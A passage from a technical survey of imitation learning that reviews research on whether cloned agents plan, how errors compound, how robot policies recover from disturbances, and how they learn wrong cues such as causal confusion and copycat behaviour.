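To test whether the plans affect behavior, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's activity so that it represented the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels that tested its own path, and pushed a box along the long route in 80.6% of levels that tested the box's path. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. This shows that the plans guide the agent's actions. But the edits changed only the route, and the agent still put the boxes on the targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the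 agent would stop pursuing the targets if they lost their value.

Leela's network learned by copying and the Sokoban agent learned from reward, but both represent future actions and use those representations to choose their current ones. Copying alone is therefore no reason to assume that a network lacks look-ahead, at least when its demonstrator searched ahead and its training data covered many positions.

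### When a network finds the answer but doesn't use it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same Leela network often finds a winning move but outputs a different one. A network processes its input in a series of layers, and the team read off Leela's top-ranked move after each one. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output was different. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

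In most of these puzzles, the winning move was a sacrifice or another aggressive move, and the network chose something quieter. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. When they edited its activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network also has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network played. The network contained the information needed for a better choice, but the part that selects moves did not use it.

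The team ran the search that generates Leela's training targets on the same puzzles to check whether the network had copied its caution from the demonstrator. On average, 93.1% of the search went to the correct move, so a perfect copy would have played it too. The network had instead learned a habit that works in most positions and applied it where the demonstrator would not have.

A language model showed a related weakness in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. OpenAI had trained the model by imitation, on text, and then by reward, with reinforcement learning. Its task was to reach a goal square on a grid. Probes could read the rough locations of the agent and the goal from the model's activity. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the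 model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves off the shortest path went toward the key. Representing the goal's location did not stop the model from moving toward an object that usually matters in such puzzles.

### Competence and world models

Another approach is to ask what an agent must know to behave competently. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must contain a model of its environment. In the theorem, a world model is an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Elsewhere the term is looser, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

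The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the state in full, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the dynamics never change. The agent receives a goal as an input and always acts the same way given the same goal and history. Goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one place and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate each transition probability P with an error of at most:

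√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. For example, the mouse on icy ground lands where it intends with probability 0.75. An experimenter could ask it to step right 20 times from the same square and let it choose between the goal of landing on the right more than k times and the goal of landing there at most k times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. A competent mouse chooses "more than k" when k is 5 and "at most k" when k is 19. It switches when k is around 15, and dividing that by 20 gives the probability of 0.75. With δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals of up to 11 subgoals and 0.065 for goals of up to 101.

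Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for an agent whose goals concern only the next state, because such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing any transition probability. A cloned policy does not fall under this exception merely because its training loss scores one action at a time. A courier's next turn may serve a delivery twenty turns later, and a network that copies the courier well enough could succeed at long tasks.

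The theorem applies to any agent that meets its conditions, however it was trained. It is doubtful that existing cloned policies meet them. VPT and NitroGen have no input for a goal, so an experimenter can't offer them the bets. Gato and the 2026 version of Pixels2Play accept a task as input, but neither has shown competence at many combinations of goals within one environment, which the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues cite Gato among agents that generalize across many tasks without an explicit model, but Gato's scores are for separate tasks.

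The other conditions are less of an obstacle. In experiments with a small simulated environment, the team recovered fairly accurate models from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to partially observed environments and to agents that choose at random, provided that a random agent's failure rate δ is below one half. It also needs a smaller set of goals.

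Even if an agent met every condition, the theorem would show only that it contains a world model. The theorem takes the goal as given, so it can't establish where the goal comes from or whether the agent has one of its own. Richens and colleagues point out that it also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

### Predicting the future without choosing it

Some robot policies, called world-action models, first predict what will happen next, often as video, and then infer the action that would go with it. The second step resembles what VPT's inverse dynamics model does, except that the future frames are predicted. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that under ideal conditions this two-step method gives the same policy as ordinary cloning, even though it looks like planning because the robot seems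 to imagine an outcome and then bring it about.

Recall the courier who took the High Street nine times out of ten and the canal path once. At the fork, a world-action model trained on these recordings predicts a view of shops with probability 0.9 and a view of water with probability 0.1. It then infers the turn that goes with the view. The robot therefore takes the High Street 90% of the time, just like a direct clone. In general, with y for the future:

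Σ p(y | h) p(a | h, y) = p(a | h)

The predicted future does not affect the sum. A planner, by contrast, predicts what would follow from each action and compares the results. It would choose the canal path because a return of 7 is better than a return of 4.

Yu's equality assumes unlimited data, perfect training, the same inputs for both policies and a system that samples futures in proportion to their probability. In practice, world-action models may do better than direct clones because predicting video helps them learn from limited data. The equality also fails if the system selects among futures. A robot that always acted on the most likely future would never take the canal path. One that generated many futures and picked the one with the earliest delivery would be choosing by outcome.

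The trained parts of a world-action model may contain what a planner needs, because dividing p(y | h) p(a | h, y) by p(a | h) gives p(y | h, a), the distribution of futures that followed each action in the recordings. A planner can rely on this only if the couriers sometimes took the action and no unrecorded fact influenced both their choice and the result. Otherwise, the recordings may not be enough to determine which action is best. Yu gives an example in which the demonstrator always takes an action worth 1/2, while the untried alternative is worth 1 in one world and 0 in another. Because the recordings are identical in both worlds, any policy learned from them falls short of the best by at least 1/4 in one of them. A clone, which never tries the alternative, can fall short by 1/2. Trying the alternative once would be enough to determine which action is better.

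### From representing a goal to pursuing it

Karvonen's chess network shows how a system can model its demonstrators well without sharing their aim. The larger version won 16.7% of its games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a standard chess program, when play began from positions reached by 20 random moves. Shifting its internal activity in the direction associated with strong players raised its win rate to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, the same kind of edit raised the win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%.

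Karvonen suggests that the random moves may have looked like the work of weak players, so the network predicted that weak moves would follow. If so, the network could have played better but didn't, because better moves were a less likely continuation of the game. A player trying to win would have made the better moves. More training or a larger network would not necessarily remove this difference, since a better imitator also predicts its demonstrators' mistakes more accurately.

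The delivery robot could have the same problem with destinations. Even if overwriting the destination in its network sent it to the clinic instead of the bakery, it might have learned only the routes that couriers took to the clinic. If a flood closed all of those routes, it would need to find one that no courier had demonstrated. It could also fail the changed-payoff test. A network that represents where the courier was heading may still send the robot to the old door after a message that the customer has moved, because a courier who had not seen the message would have gone there.

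## Errors that accumulate, and recovery from unfamiliar states

A delivery robot's own mistakes can take it where no courier has been, even without a flood. Suppose it turns slightly wide at a corner and puts one wheel on the grass. The courier always stayed on the road, so the recordings contain nothing like this view, and the network's next action is more likely to be wrong too. That action may take the robot farther onto the grass, into a state even less like the recordings. Such errors therefore test whether the robot can recover from unfamiliar states, even when no one has planned a test.

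### How one mistake leads to others

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a trip has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, with 1 for being off the road. Let εₜ be the chance that, in the states the courier reaches at step t, the robot would choose a different action from the courier. The average of εₜ over the trip is ε. Until its first mistake, a robot driving alone passes through the same states as the courier, so the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. In the worst case it never recovers and pays 1 for that step and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives:

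extra cost ≤ Σ εₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ εₜ = T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 out of a possible 100. The robot reaches this bound if all its mistakes come at the start. An error rate of 0.1 on the first step and zero afterwards still averages 0.001 over the trip, and a 0.1 chance of losing all 100 steps gives an expected loss of 10. If the errors are spread evenly over the trip, the worst case is about 5.

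The robot learns nothing about the grass because its training data includes only states the courier reached while driving. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduces DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), an algorithm that collects data from states the learner reaches. The robot drives, and the courier labels each state it visits with the action the courier would have taken there. The engineers add these labeled states to the earlier data, retrain the robot and repeat the process.

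To bound the cost, compare trips on which the robot drives for a while and the courier then takes over. Moving the handover one step later matters only if the robot's action at that step differs from the courier's. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the cost when the courier drives from then on. If ε is now the robot's error rate in the states it visits itself, moving the handover back one step at a time, until the robot drives the whole trip, gives:

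extra cost ≤ uTε

If a wrong action adds at most one step to the courier's trip, then u = 1, and the bound is 0.1 instead of 10. Doubling the trip to 200 steps raises the two bounds to 0.2 and 40. The comparison slightly favors DAgger, because an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to achieve over a wider range of states, and the algorithm's full guarantee adds a constant. The advantage also depends on the courier being able to recover from its mistakes. If one wrong turn puts it in a canal, u can be as large as 100 on the original 100-step trip, and the bound returns to 10.

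Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two games. In a kart race on a track with open edges, a policy cloned from a human player did not improve with more of the player's laps, because they were all similar and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The clone often got stuck against an obstacle, since the recordings never showed how to get free. DAgger's policies learned to escape after the planner labeled those positions.

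The stuck clone failed a recovery test, but DAgger's success does not show that it pursues a goal, because the planner supplied the escape. DAgger's objective measures agreement with the demonstrator, not outcomes. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) gives the example of a car learning to drive along a cliff. If the expert always labels a falling car "go straight", a car that drives off immediately can easily learn to agree with the expert. Because DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad, it may learn to drive off the cliff.

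### When a longer task need not be harder

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning can avoid this dependence on the length of the task. It analyzes the log loss, which is the cloning loss from the courier example, instead of the number of wrong actions. Let ρ be the chance that the robot and the courier disagree at least once during a trip. This chance is the same whichever of them drives, because the two trips are identical until the first disagreement. If the return from a trip lies between 0 and R, disagreement can reduce it by at most R, so the expected reduction is at most Rρ.

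The log loss adds up over a whole recording, which allows Foster and colleagues to bound ρ directly. They don't have to bound the error at each step and then multiply by T. For n recorded trips, their result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

lost return ≤ 8R log(2|Π| / δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 recordings, R = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.85, whether the trip lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

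This result holds only if the candidates include the courier's exact policy and use the same network at every step, as modern agents do. With a separate network for each step, |Π| can grow so quickly with T that the bound depends on T again. The total return R must also stay fixed. If the robot can earn up to one point at every step, then R = T and the bound grows in proportion to T, which is still better than T². The courier must also always act the same way in the same state. If the courier sometimes chooses at random, the error generally shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n.

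Under these conditions, DAgger cannot improve on cloning for some sets of candidate policies, though it can for others. In one of Foster and colleagues' examples, the expert's first action is very hard to predict but a wrong one is easy to correct, so an interactive learner can learn the correction instead of the first action.

The team also tested the prediction on clones of agents trained by reinforcement learning. Each clone had the same architecture as its demonstrator, so in principle it could match the demonstrator exactly. Longer episodes did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. They did increase it in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences required a more complex demonstrator. A network is less likely to be able to match a human demonstrator exactly, and in practice it may also learn to rely on the wrong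 cue.

### Why steering differs from pressing buttons

A cloned game agent can press exactly the button that the player pressed, but a robot will almost never match the courier's steering angle exactly, because the angle can take any value. If an error of even a hundredth of a degree counts as a disagreement, the chance of at least one disagreement is close to 1, and Foster and colleagues' bound becomes useless. The T²ε bound has the same problem when ε counts inexact matches.

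In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that the difficulty isn't only a result of how error is measured. They construct tasks on which execution error after T steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the training data, up to a ceiling. A one-millimeter deviation that grows by 5% at each step reaches 13 centimeters after 100 steps and 17 meters after 200.

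In these tasks, the physical system is stable, so the effects of a small push fade both with no control and with the demonstrator in control. But the learner doesn't know the system's exact dynamics, and the demonstrations fit two possible systems. The demonstrator's corrections for each system keep it stable but would amplify errors in the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both systems but would fail to copy the demonstrator. A smooth policy that copies well therefore amplifies its own errors in at least one of them.

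The result covers any method that learns only from recordings and produces a smooth policy with the same amount of randomness in every state. Knowing the reward does not help such a method, because it lacks information about the dynamics. If the system itself may be unstable, no method that learns only from the demonstrator's recordings can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case.

The two results are compatible. Foster and colleagues give an upper limit on error when exact copying is possible, as it is with key presses or words. Simchowitz and colleagues show how bad the worst case can be when copying is only approximate. Ordinary robot tasks may be much easier than that worst case, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot did well with continuous actions. Gato divides motor commands into 1,024 bins, so the bins can be copied exactly, but rounding leaves a small error that can grow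 exponentially in the hardest systems.

### Action chunks, added noise and nearby examples

Many robot policies predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry it out before using a new camera image. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that sufficiently long chunks keep errors from growing exponentially when the system is stable on its own. The robot does not react to small deviations during a chunk, so they fade, whereas a learned correction might enlarge them. Many robot arms are close to stable in this sense because a separate controller keeps moving the arm toward the commanded position.

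For systems that are not stable on their own, Zhang and colleagues add random noise to some of the demonstrator's actions and record the actions the demonstrator intended. This is like nudging the courier's steering wheel and recording how the courier corrects. The added noise makes the data cover states just off the usual path. The researchers prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially without DAgger's repeated rounds, provided the demonstrator's policy recovers from small disturbances. In a simulated running task, noise worked about as well as interactive methods such as DAgger. In a humanoid task, noise was more reliable, partly because early learners can reach states that teach them little.

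*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy that leaves the recordings unchanged and looks up the most similar recorded states while it runs. For each one, it predicts an action from what the demonstrator did there and how the current state differs, then averages the predictions. This improved performance by 15% to 46% over ordinary behavior cloning.

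All of these methods can help a robot return to its path after a small push, but they do so by extending the copying or making it steadier. Success after a small push is therefore weak evidence that the robot pursues the outcome.

### How large robot policies recover

Several teams have tested vision-language-action models with larger disturbances, which are more demanding. These networks take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Most are pretrained on images and text, then learn to control a robot mainly by copying demonstrations.

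In *RoboRecover*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used two simulators to collect 2,000 states in which a task had gone wrong, for example because the robot had dropped an object. They recreated each state by replaying the actions that had led to it, so every policy started from the same position. UnifoLM, a model from the robot maker Unitree, completed 98.8% of tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, from the normal start but only 48.0% from the disturbed states. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 recovered best, dropping from 94.2% to 64.4%. These rates depend on how the team chose the states, because they discarded those from which a group of reference policies almost always or almost never succeeded.

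In the second simulator, Li and colleagues also returned four policies to states caused by their own mistakes. Each recovered in 15% to 20% of attempts, while the best of the other policies recovered from the same states in 58% to 70%. Selection explains part of this gap, since the team took the states from runs that the original policy had failed. But the other policies' successes show that the task was still possible for that robot body. In LIBERO, π0.5's success rate rose from 64.4% to 74.0% when the team started it 30 steps earlier, before the deviation had fully developed.

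The kind of recovery matters as well. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, collected 2,178 failures that had occurred while robot policies carried out LIBERO tasks, and sorted them by what the robot would have to do next. The results for one model, OpenVLA-OFT, on two groups of tasks are typical:

| What recovery requires | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying the same action | 56.4% | 56.9% |
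| Adapting the action to a slightly changed object | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| Restoring a displaced object before continuing | 25.1% | 8.9% |
| Removing an obstruction elsewhere in the scene | 7.9% | 3.9% |

If a missed grasp leaves the object in place, the scene looks much as it did before the attempt, so a policy can try again by copying what demonstrators did at that stage. Clearing an obstruction requires an action that wasn't part of the original task, so copying the usual sequence doesn't help. One would expect copying to produce the decline in the table, although the later recoveries also require more skill.

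Liu and colleagues then trained two models on a mixture of ordinary demonstrations and human recoveries from failed states. OpenVLA-OFT's average recovery rate rose from 20.8% to 25.4%, but its success on ordinary tasks fell from 97.1% to 96.6%. The other model, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, gained 3.4 points on recovery and 0.7 on ordinary tasks. Learning to continue from selected failures apparently did little to help the robots recover from the failures they produced themselves in ordinary runs.

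Corrections can have a larger effect. *RePO-VLA* (2026) quadrupled the number of recovery demonstrations for two tasks on real robot arms. Under deliberate disturbances, the resulting policy's success rate was 55 percentage points higher than that of π0.5. However, the training method goes beyond cloning, so the demonstrations alone may not account for the gain.

Shorter chunks also helped in Liu and colleagues' tests, where recovery fell as the chunk grew from 4 actions to 32. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' findings because the disturbances differ. A long chunk stops a policy from amplifying small errors, but after the robot drops an object, it also commits the robot to actions that no longer make sense.

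Results on real robots are often worse. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), π0.5 recovered from 30.8% of intermediate failures without help, while ACT, a smaller policy trained by imitation, recovered from 2 of 31. In *Imagining Recovery* (2026), experimenters disturbed a robot at three points in its tasks. The policy alone succeeded in 21 of 100 trials, including 9 of 20 after something hit the arm and 4 of 20 after someone rearranged the scene. With a recovery module added and its weights unchanged, it succeeded in 90 of 100. After a rearrangement, the module put back some of the displaced objects and left those that didn't matter for the task.

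*Back to the Familiar Future* (2026) reports a similar pattern in selected examples. After someone shifted the gripper or the target, the robot failed when it predicted a new future from the disturbed scene, but succeeded when it aimed for a future it had generated before the task began. In both projects, the policy seems to have had much of the skill it needed but could not always return on its own to states where that skill applied.

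### Separating copied recovery from missing skill

An agent that passes a recovery test may only be copying recoveries from its training data, because demonstrators also make mistakes and correct them. For example, if a courier takes a wrong turn and backs out of it, the recording shows how to recover from that mistake. *EgoRecovery* (2026) tests a robot in states that differ from those in its recovery training but belong to the same families of failure. This is a sensible way to measure whether the training worked, but the robot can do well by copying the recoveries it saw. Copying is harder to rule out for models such as π0.5, whose training data are so large and varied that they may contain many recoveries recorded by accident.

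A disturbance may also leave the robot in a state similar to those in its training data. In selected recordings from *ARSTAG* (2026), an operator moves a brick while a robot is reaching for it, and the robot follows the brick and picks it up. If the training data included bricks in many positions, the new scene may resemble an ordinary starting point.

Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a missed grasp shows that a robot failed but not why. The robot's estimate of the object's position may have been out of date, its grip unsuitable or its movement too late.

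An experiment with the delivery robot could distinguish between these explanations. In a simulator, engineers could train one robot on all of the courier's recordings and another on the same recordings with every escape from an enclosed space removed. They would then put each robot in a walled yard with two gates and test it with two addresses, each best reached through a different gate. A robot relying on a copied habit, such as "back up and turn left", would go to the same gate both times. The better gate should be on the side of the yard facing away from the address, so that simply driving toward the address would not lead the robot to that gate.

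The engineers would also test skill separately by giving each gate as a destination. If the robot without escape recordings can reach either gate when told to, but drives into the wall when the address is beyond it, then it has the driving skill but does not use it to make the delivery. If it can't reach the gates even when they are the destination, the engineers can't infer anything about its goal from its failure. If it leaves by the right gate for each address, in many differently shaped yards, neither a recorded escape nor a fixed habit explains its success.

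Existing experiments include parts of this design. Li and colleagues showed that other policies could finish from the same states, but not that the failing policy had the required skill. *Imagining Recovery* tested one unchanged policy with and without help, but the helper did part of the recovery. To complete the design, researchers would need to know which recoveries the training data contained and test the failing policy on each movement that recovery requires.

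## Causal confusion, or learning the wrong cue

A cloned robot can fail even on ordinary streets if it has learned to predict the courier's actions from the wrong information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes and stays on while the driver keeps braking, so the network can predict most of the braking from the light. When driving on its own, the network would never brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after the car has started to brake. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden would have to use the view of the road, and would drive well.

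This error is called causal confusion, which means predicting the demonstrator's action from a cue that accompanies it instead of from its cause. Suppose the courier brakes for 20 frames out of every 200, and the light lags the brake by one frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of braking and the first frame after release, but right on the other 198 frames, or 99%. When the robot drives alone by this rule, the light is off at the start, so the robot never brakes.

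A rule about pedestrians would be right on all 200 frames. But a network may learn the rule about the light first, because the light always looks the same, while pedestrians vary in size, clothing and position. After that, only 1% of the frames train it toward the pedestrian rule.

### Why held-out recordings don't reveal the problem

The dashboard gives the network more information but can make it drive worse. What the courier was doing a moment earlier affects both the light and the courier's next action, so p(brake | light on) is high in the recordings. If an engineer switched the light on by hand, the courier would not brake, so p(brake | do(light on)) is low, where "do" means that someone sets the light from outside. Once the robot is driving, its own actions control the light, and the correlation in the recordings becomes a poor guide to when to brake.

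Engineers usually check a network by measuring its loss on recordings they kept out of training. This misses causal confusion because the same courier made those recordings, and the light accompanies braking in them too.

De Haan and colleagues demonstrated this on five simulated tasks: driving a car up a mountain, controlling a hopping robot and playing three Atari games. For each task, they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one also received the demonstrator's previous action. In the Atari games, this action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both networks predicted held-out actions almost perfectly, but the one that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other, or failed completely. In Pong, it scored lower even though its held-out loss was also lower.

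They also cite another team's results from a realistic driving game, which compared a network that saw the car's recent path with one that did not. The network that saw the path had a lower prediction error on held-out data (0.83 against 0.99), but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

### Finding the right causes with a few trials

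To fix the problem, de Haan and colleagues search for the inputs that actually caused the demonstrator's actions. Each of n inputs either is a cause or isn't, so there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Three inputs give eight sets, and the 30 inputs they used for Pong give about a billion. They train one network to act on any of these sets. At each training step they pick a set at random, replace the other inputs with zeros and tell the network which set it has:

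π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G)

Here X is the list of inputs, G is a list of ones and zeros that marks the chosen inputs, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists item by item.

They then choose among the sets either by letting the network act with different sets and comparing the returns, or by asking the demonstrator what to do in states where the network's actions differ most between sets. To avoid trying a billion sets, they use the results to estimate a separate weight for each input. In the driving example, trips would go better when the network ignored the dashboard, so the weight on the light would fall.

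Comparing returns identified the true causes within tens of episodes on the mountain car and the hopping robot. Expert queries also worked on both tasks. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on the mountain car and tens of thousands on the hopping robot. In Pong and one other Atari game, comparing returns restored the score to what the network achieved without the misleading number, but expert queries did not help.

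The method needs inputs that separate causes from other information. When the team mixed the mountain car's inputs together mathematically, the reward after expert queries fell from −140 to −165. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) presents a later method that uses neither rewards nor expert queries. It varies the starting state and uses the results to decide which inputs to hide.

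Comparing returns adds a little reinforcement learning to cloning, because the results of the network's own actions now help determine its policy. But the comparison only selects among ways of copying the demonstrator, so the network can't learn from it an action that none of those copies would take.

### Policies that repeat their previous action

De Haan and colleagues gave the network the previous action directly, but a network can often infer it from a few past observations. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call the resulting failure the copycat problem. Suppose a car waits at a red light for 50 frames and then drives for 50. The rule "repeat the previous action" predicts every action correctly except the first press of the accelerator, but a car that follows this rule on its own never leaves the light.

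Wen and colleagues propose that the problem arises when the demonstrator's actions change slowly and the observations reveal its previous action. To detect this, they trained a small network to predict each action from the nine before it. On all six simulated robots, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large. Clones with more predictable actions tended to earn less reward. One walking robot fell because it kept its right knee straight, and some clones of a running robot never started to move.

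Their remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal summary of its observations, and they train the policy to make that prediction fail. But the previous action is often the correct next action too, so removing all information about it would remove useful information. They therefore give the second network the correct next action, so that the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. They also penalize the policy for keeping more information than it needs.

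This raised the walking robot's average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the demonstrator. On the hopping robot, a version without the penalty predicted held-out actions with about ten times the error of an ordinary clone but earned more than twice the reward, so choosing the policy with the lower held-out error would have meant choosing the worse one. Policies that worked from images did not improve significantly.

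Simpler remedies hide part of the history from the policy. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a driving system whose developers hid the car's past positions in half of the training examples. The policy in the 2025 version of Pixels2Play never received its past actions as input. Hiding the whole history also removes useful information, because a single image doesn't show how fast other cars are moving.

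### Whether larger models and more data help

Yue and colleagues built a small version of the brake-light problem to test whether scale helps. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake light is on, and three random numbers. The demonstrator brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. They measure how well the network has learned this with:

c = log p(brake | obstacle, light off) − log p(brake | no obstacle, light on)

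A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second has c = log 9, or about 2.2. If it follows the light instead, with the probabilities reversed, c is −2.2. Every network with at least one nonlinear layer approached the correct rule, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, although a linear rule would solve the problem.

More training helps here because the obstacle is visible and predicts braking perfectly, so the correct rule also has the lowest loss. In the real case, the robot may not see the hazard. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The light then still helps predict braking, no matter how many recordings there are. Hidden causes also allow self-delusion, where a model treats its own action as evidence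 about what the demonstrator knew.

Yue and colleagues used a different measure for their game-playing models. They replaced about half of the images in a sequence with images from other scenes of the same game, left the past actions unchanged, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change means that the model relies on the images instead of repeating its past actions. The score generally rose as models grew from 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters and the data grew to about 7,000 hours of play, except with the smallest dataset, which had 30 million frames.

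This is good evidence that scale reduces copycat behavior, but weaker evidence about causal confusion in general, because a policy that braked whenever it saw the brake light on the screen would also score highly. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit. More data does not fix every failure of cloning, either. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), 60 times as much data did not measurably improve a clone's results in a tabletop game.

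A team at ByteDance changed the training loss as well as the scale. Their game agent, which they describe in *Game-TARS* (2025), learned from more than 20,000 hours of play in which over 90% of actions repeated the one before. The loss gives full weight to a new action, half to its first repetition, a quarter to the next, and so on:

L = −Σ wₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ), with wₜ = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

Here k is the number of frames for which the player has taken the same action, counting the current one. If a player holds a key for 100 frames, those frames have a total weight of just under 2 instead of 100. The next change of key has a weight of 1, so it matters far more than before. The team compared models trained with and without this weighting:

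| Result | Ordinary loss | Decaying loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all recorded actions | 59% | 47% |
| Accuracy on non-repeated actions | 12% | 39% |
| Success in exploration and object tasks | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success in combat tasks | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Success in menu and crafting tasks | 37.8% | 42.3% |

The model with lower overall accuracy played better, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The gains in play were much smaller than the gain on non-repeated actions, so repetition was probably only one of the model's problems.

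The model also had habits that overrode its instructions, so it might press the space bar to jump even when the prompt assigned jumping to the up arrow. To counter this, the team randomly changed the keys in the training data and described the new keys in the prompt. They also rescaled mouse movements at random, so that the model had to infer the mouse's sensitivity from the effects of earlier movements. This prepares the model for only a limited kind of changed-dynamics test, because a model that adjusts to a new mouse sensitivity may still be unable to handle other changes in how its actions work.

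### Shortcuts in robot policies

Large robot policies show similar failures, often because of how their developers combined the data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so the background can reveal the task. When the team asked three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three reached for a Coke can instead, as they would for a task from a different laboratory's data.

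Xing and colleagues measure this overlap on a scale from 0, where the viewpoint gives no information about the task, to 1, where the task can be predicted exactly from the viewpoint. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, the value is 4 / (C + 4), where C is the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each dataset, measured in bits and added together. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the value is 1. If each has two tasks and two viewpoints, all equally common, C is 4 and the value is 0.5.

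The researchers tested the idea on a real robot arm with π0, an earlier model from the makers of π0.5. The training data paired one instruction with one camera position and a second instruction with another. When the researchers gave the second instruction from the first position, the arm often carried out the first instruction, and it succeeded in only 20% of attempts. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75%. But more variety can also hurt performance, as in a simulation where increasing the viewpoints from 2 to 10 reduced another model's success rate to zero because each task had its own viewpoint.

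Other teams found different wrong cues. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it vertically or horizontally depending on whether another book lay on top. It often chose the direction based on the background color and succeeded 44% of the time. Rebalancing the demonstrations that caused this raised the success rate to 84%. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes robots packing a fast-food order. Training scenes always started with two burgers, and the operator packed one before moving on. The robots learned to treat a single remaining burger as a sign to pack the fries, so they skipped the burger when the scene was changed to have only one.

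Ordinary benchmarks can hide such shortcuts. In *LangForce* (2026), a robot model that never saw its instructions succeeded in 44.6% of attempts, compared with 47.8% for one that did. The scenes alone were usually enough to identify the task. The policies in *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) made almost the same movements when researchers replaced the instruction with random letters, and they reached for the target's usual position even after researchers had removed the target.

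A model may even locate the right object and still follow the wrong cue. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tests π0.5 by moving the object named in the instruction. The model's attention follows the object to its new position, but the arm usually goes to the old one. By blocking different routes through the network, the researchers found that the object's location does influence the arm, but a learned link between the instruction and the old position overrides that influence.

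### The right causes and the right outcome

These robots look purposeful as long as the cue coincides with the goal. Xing and colleagues' robot arm appeared to follow instructions until they changed the viewpoint. Removing the wrong cue would fix that failure, but it would not necessarily make the arm pursue a goal.

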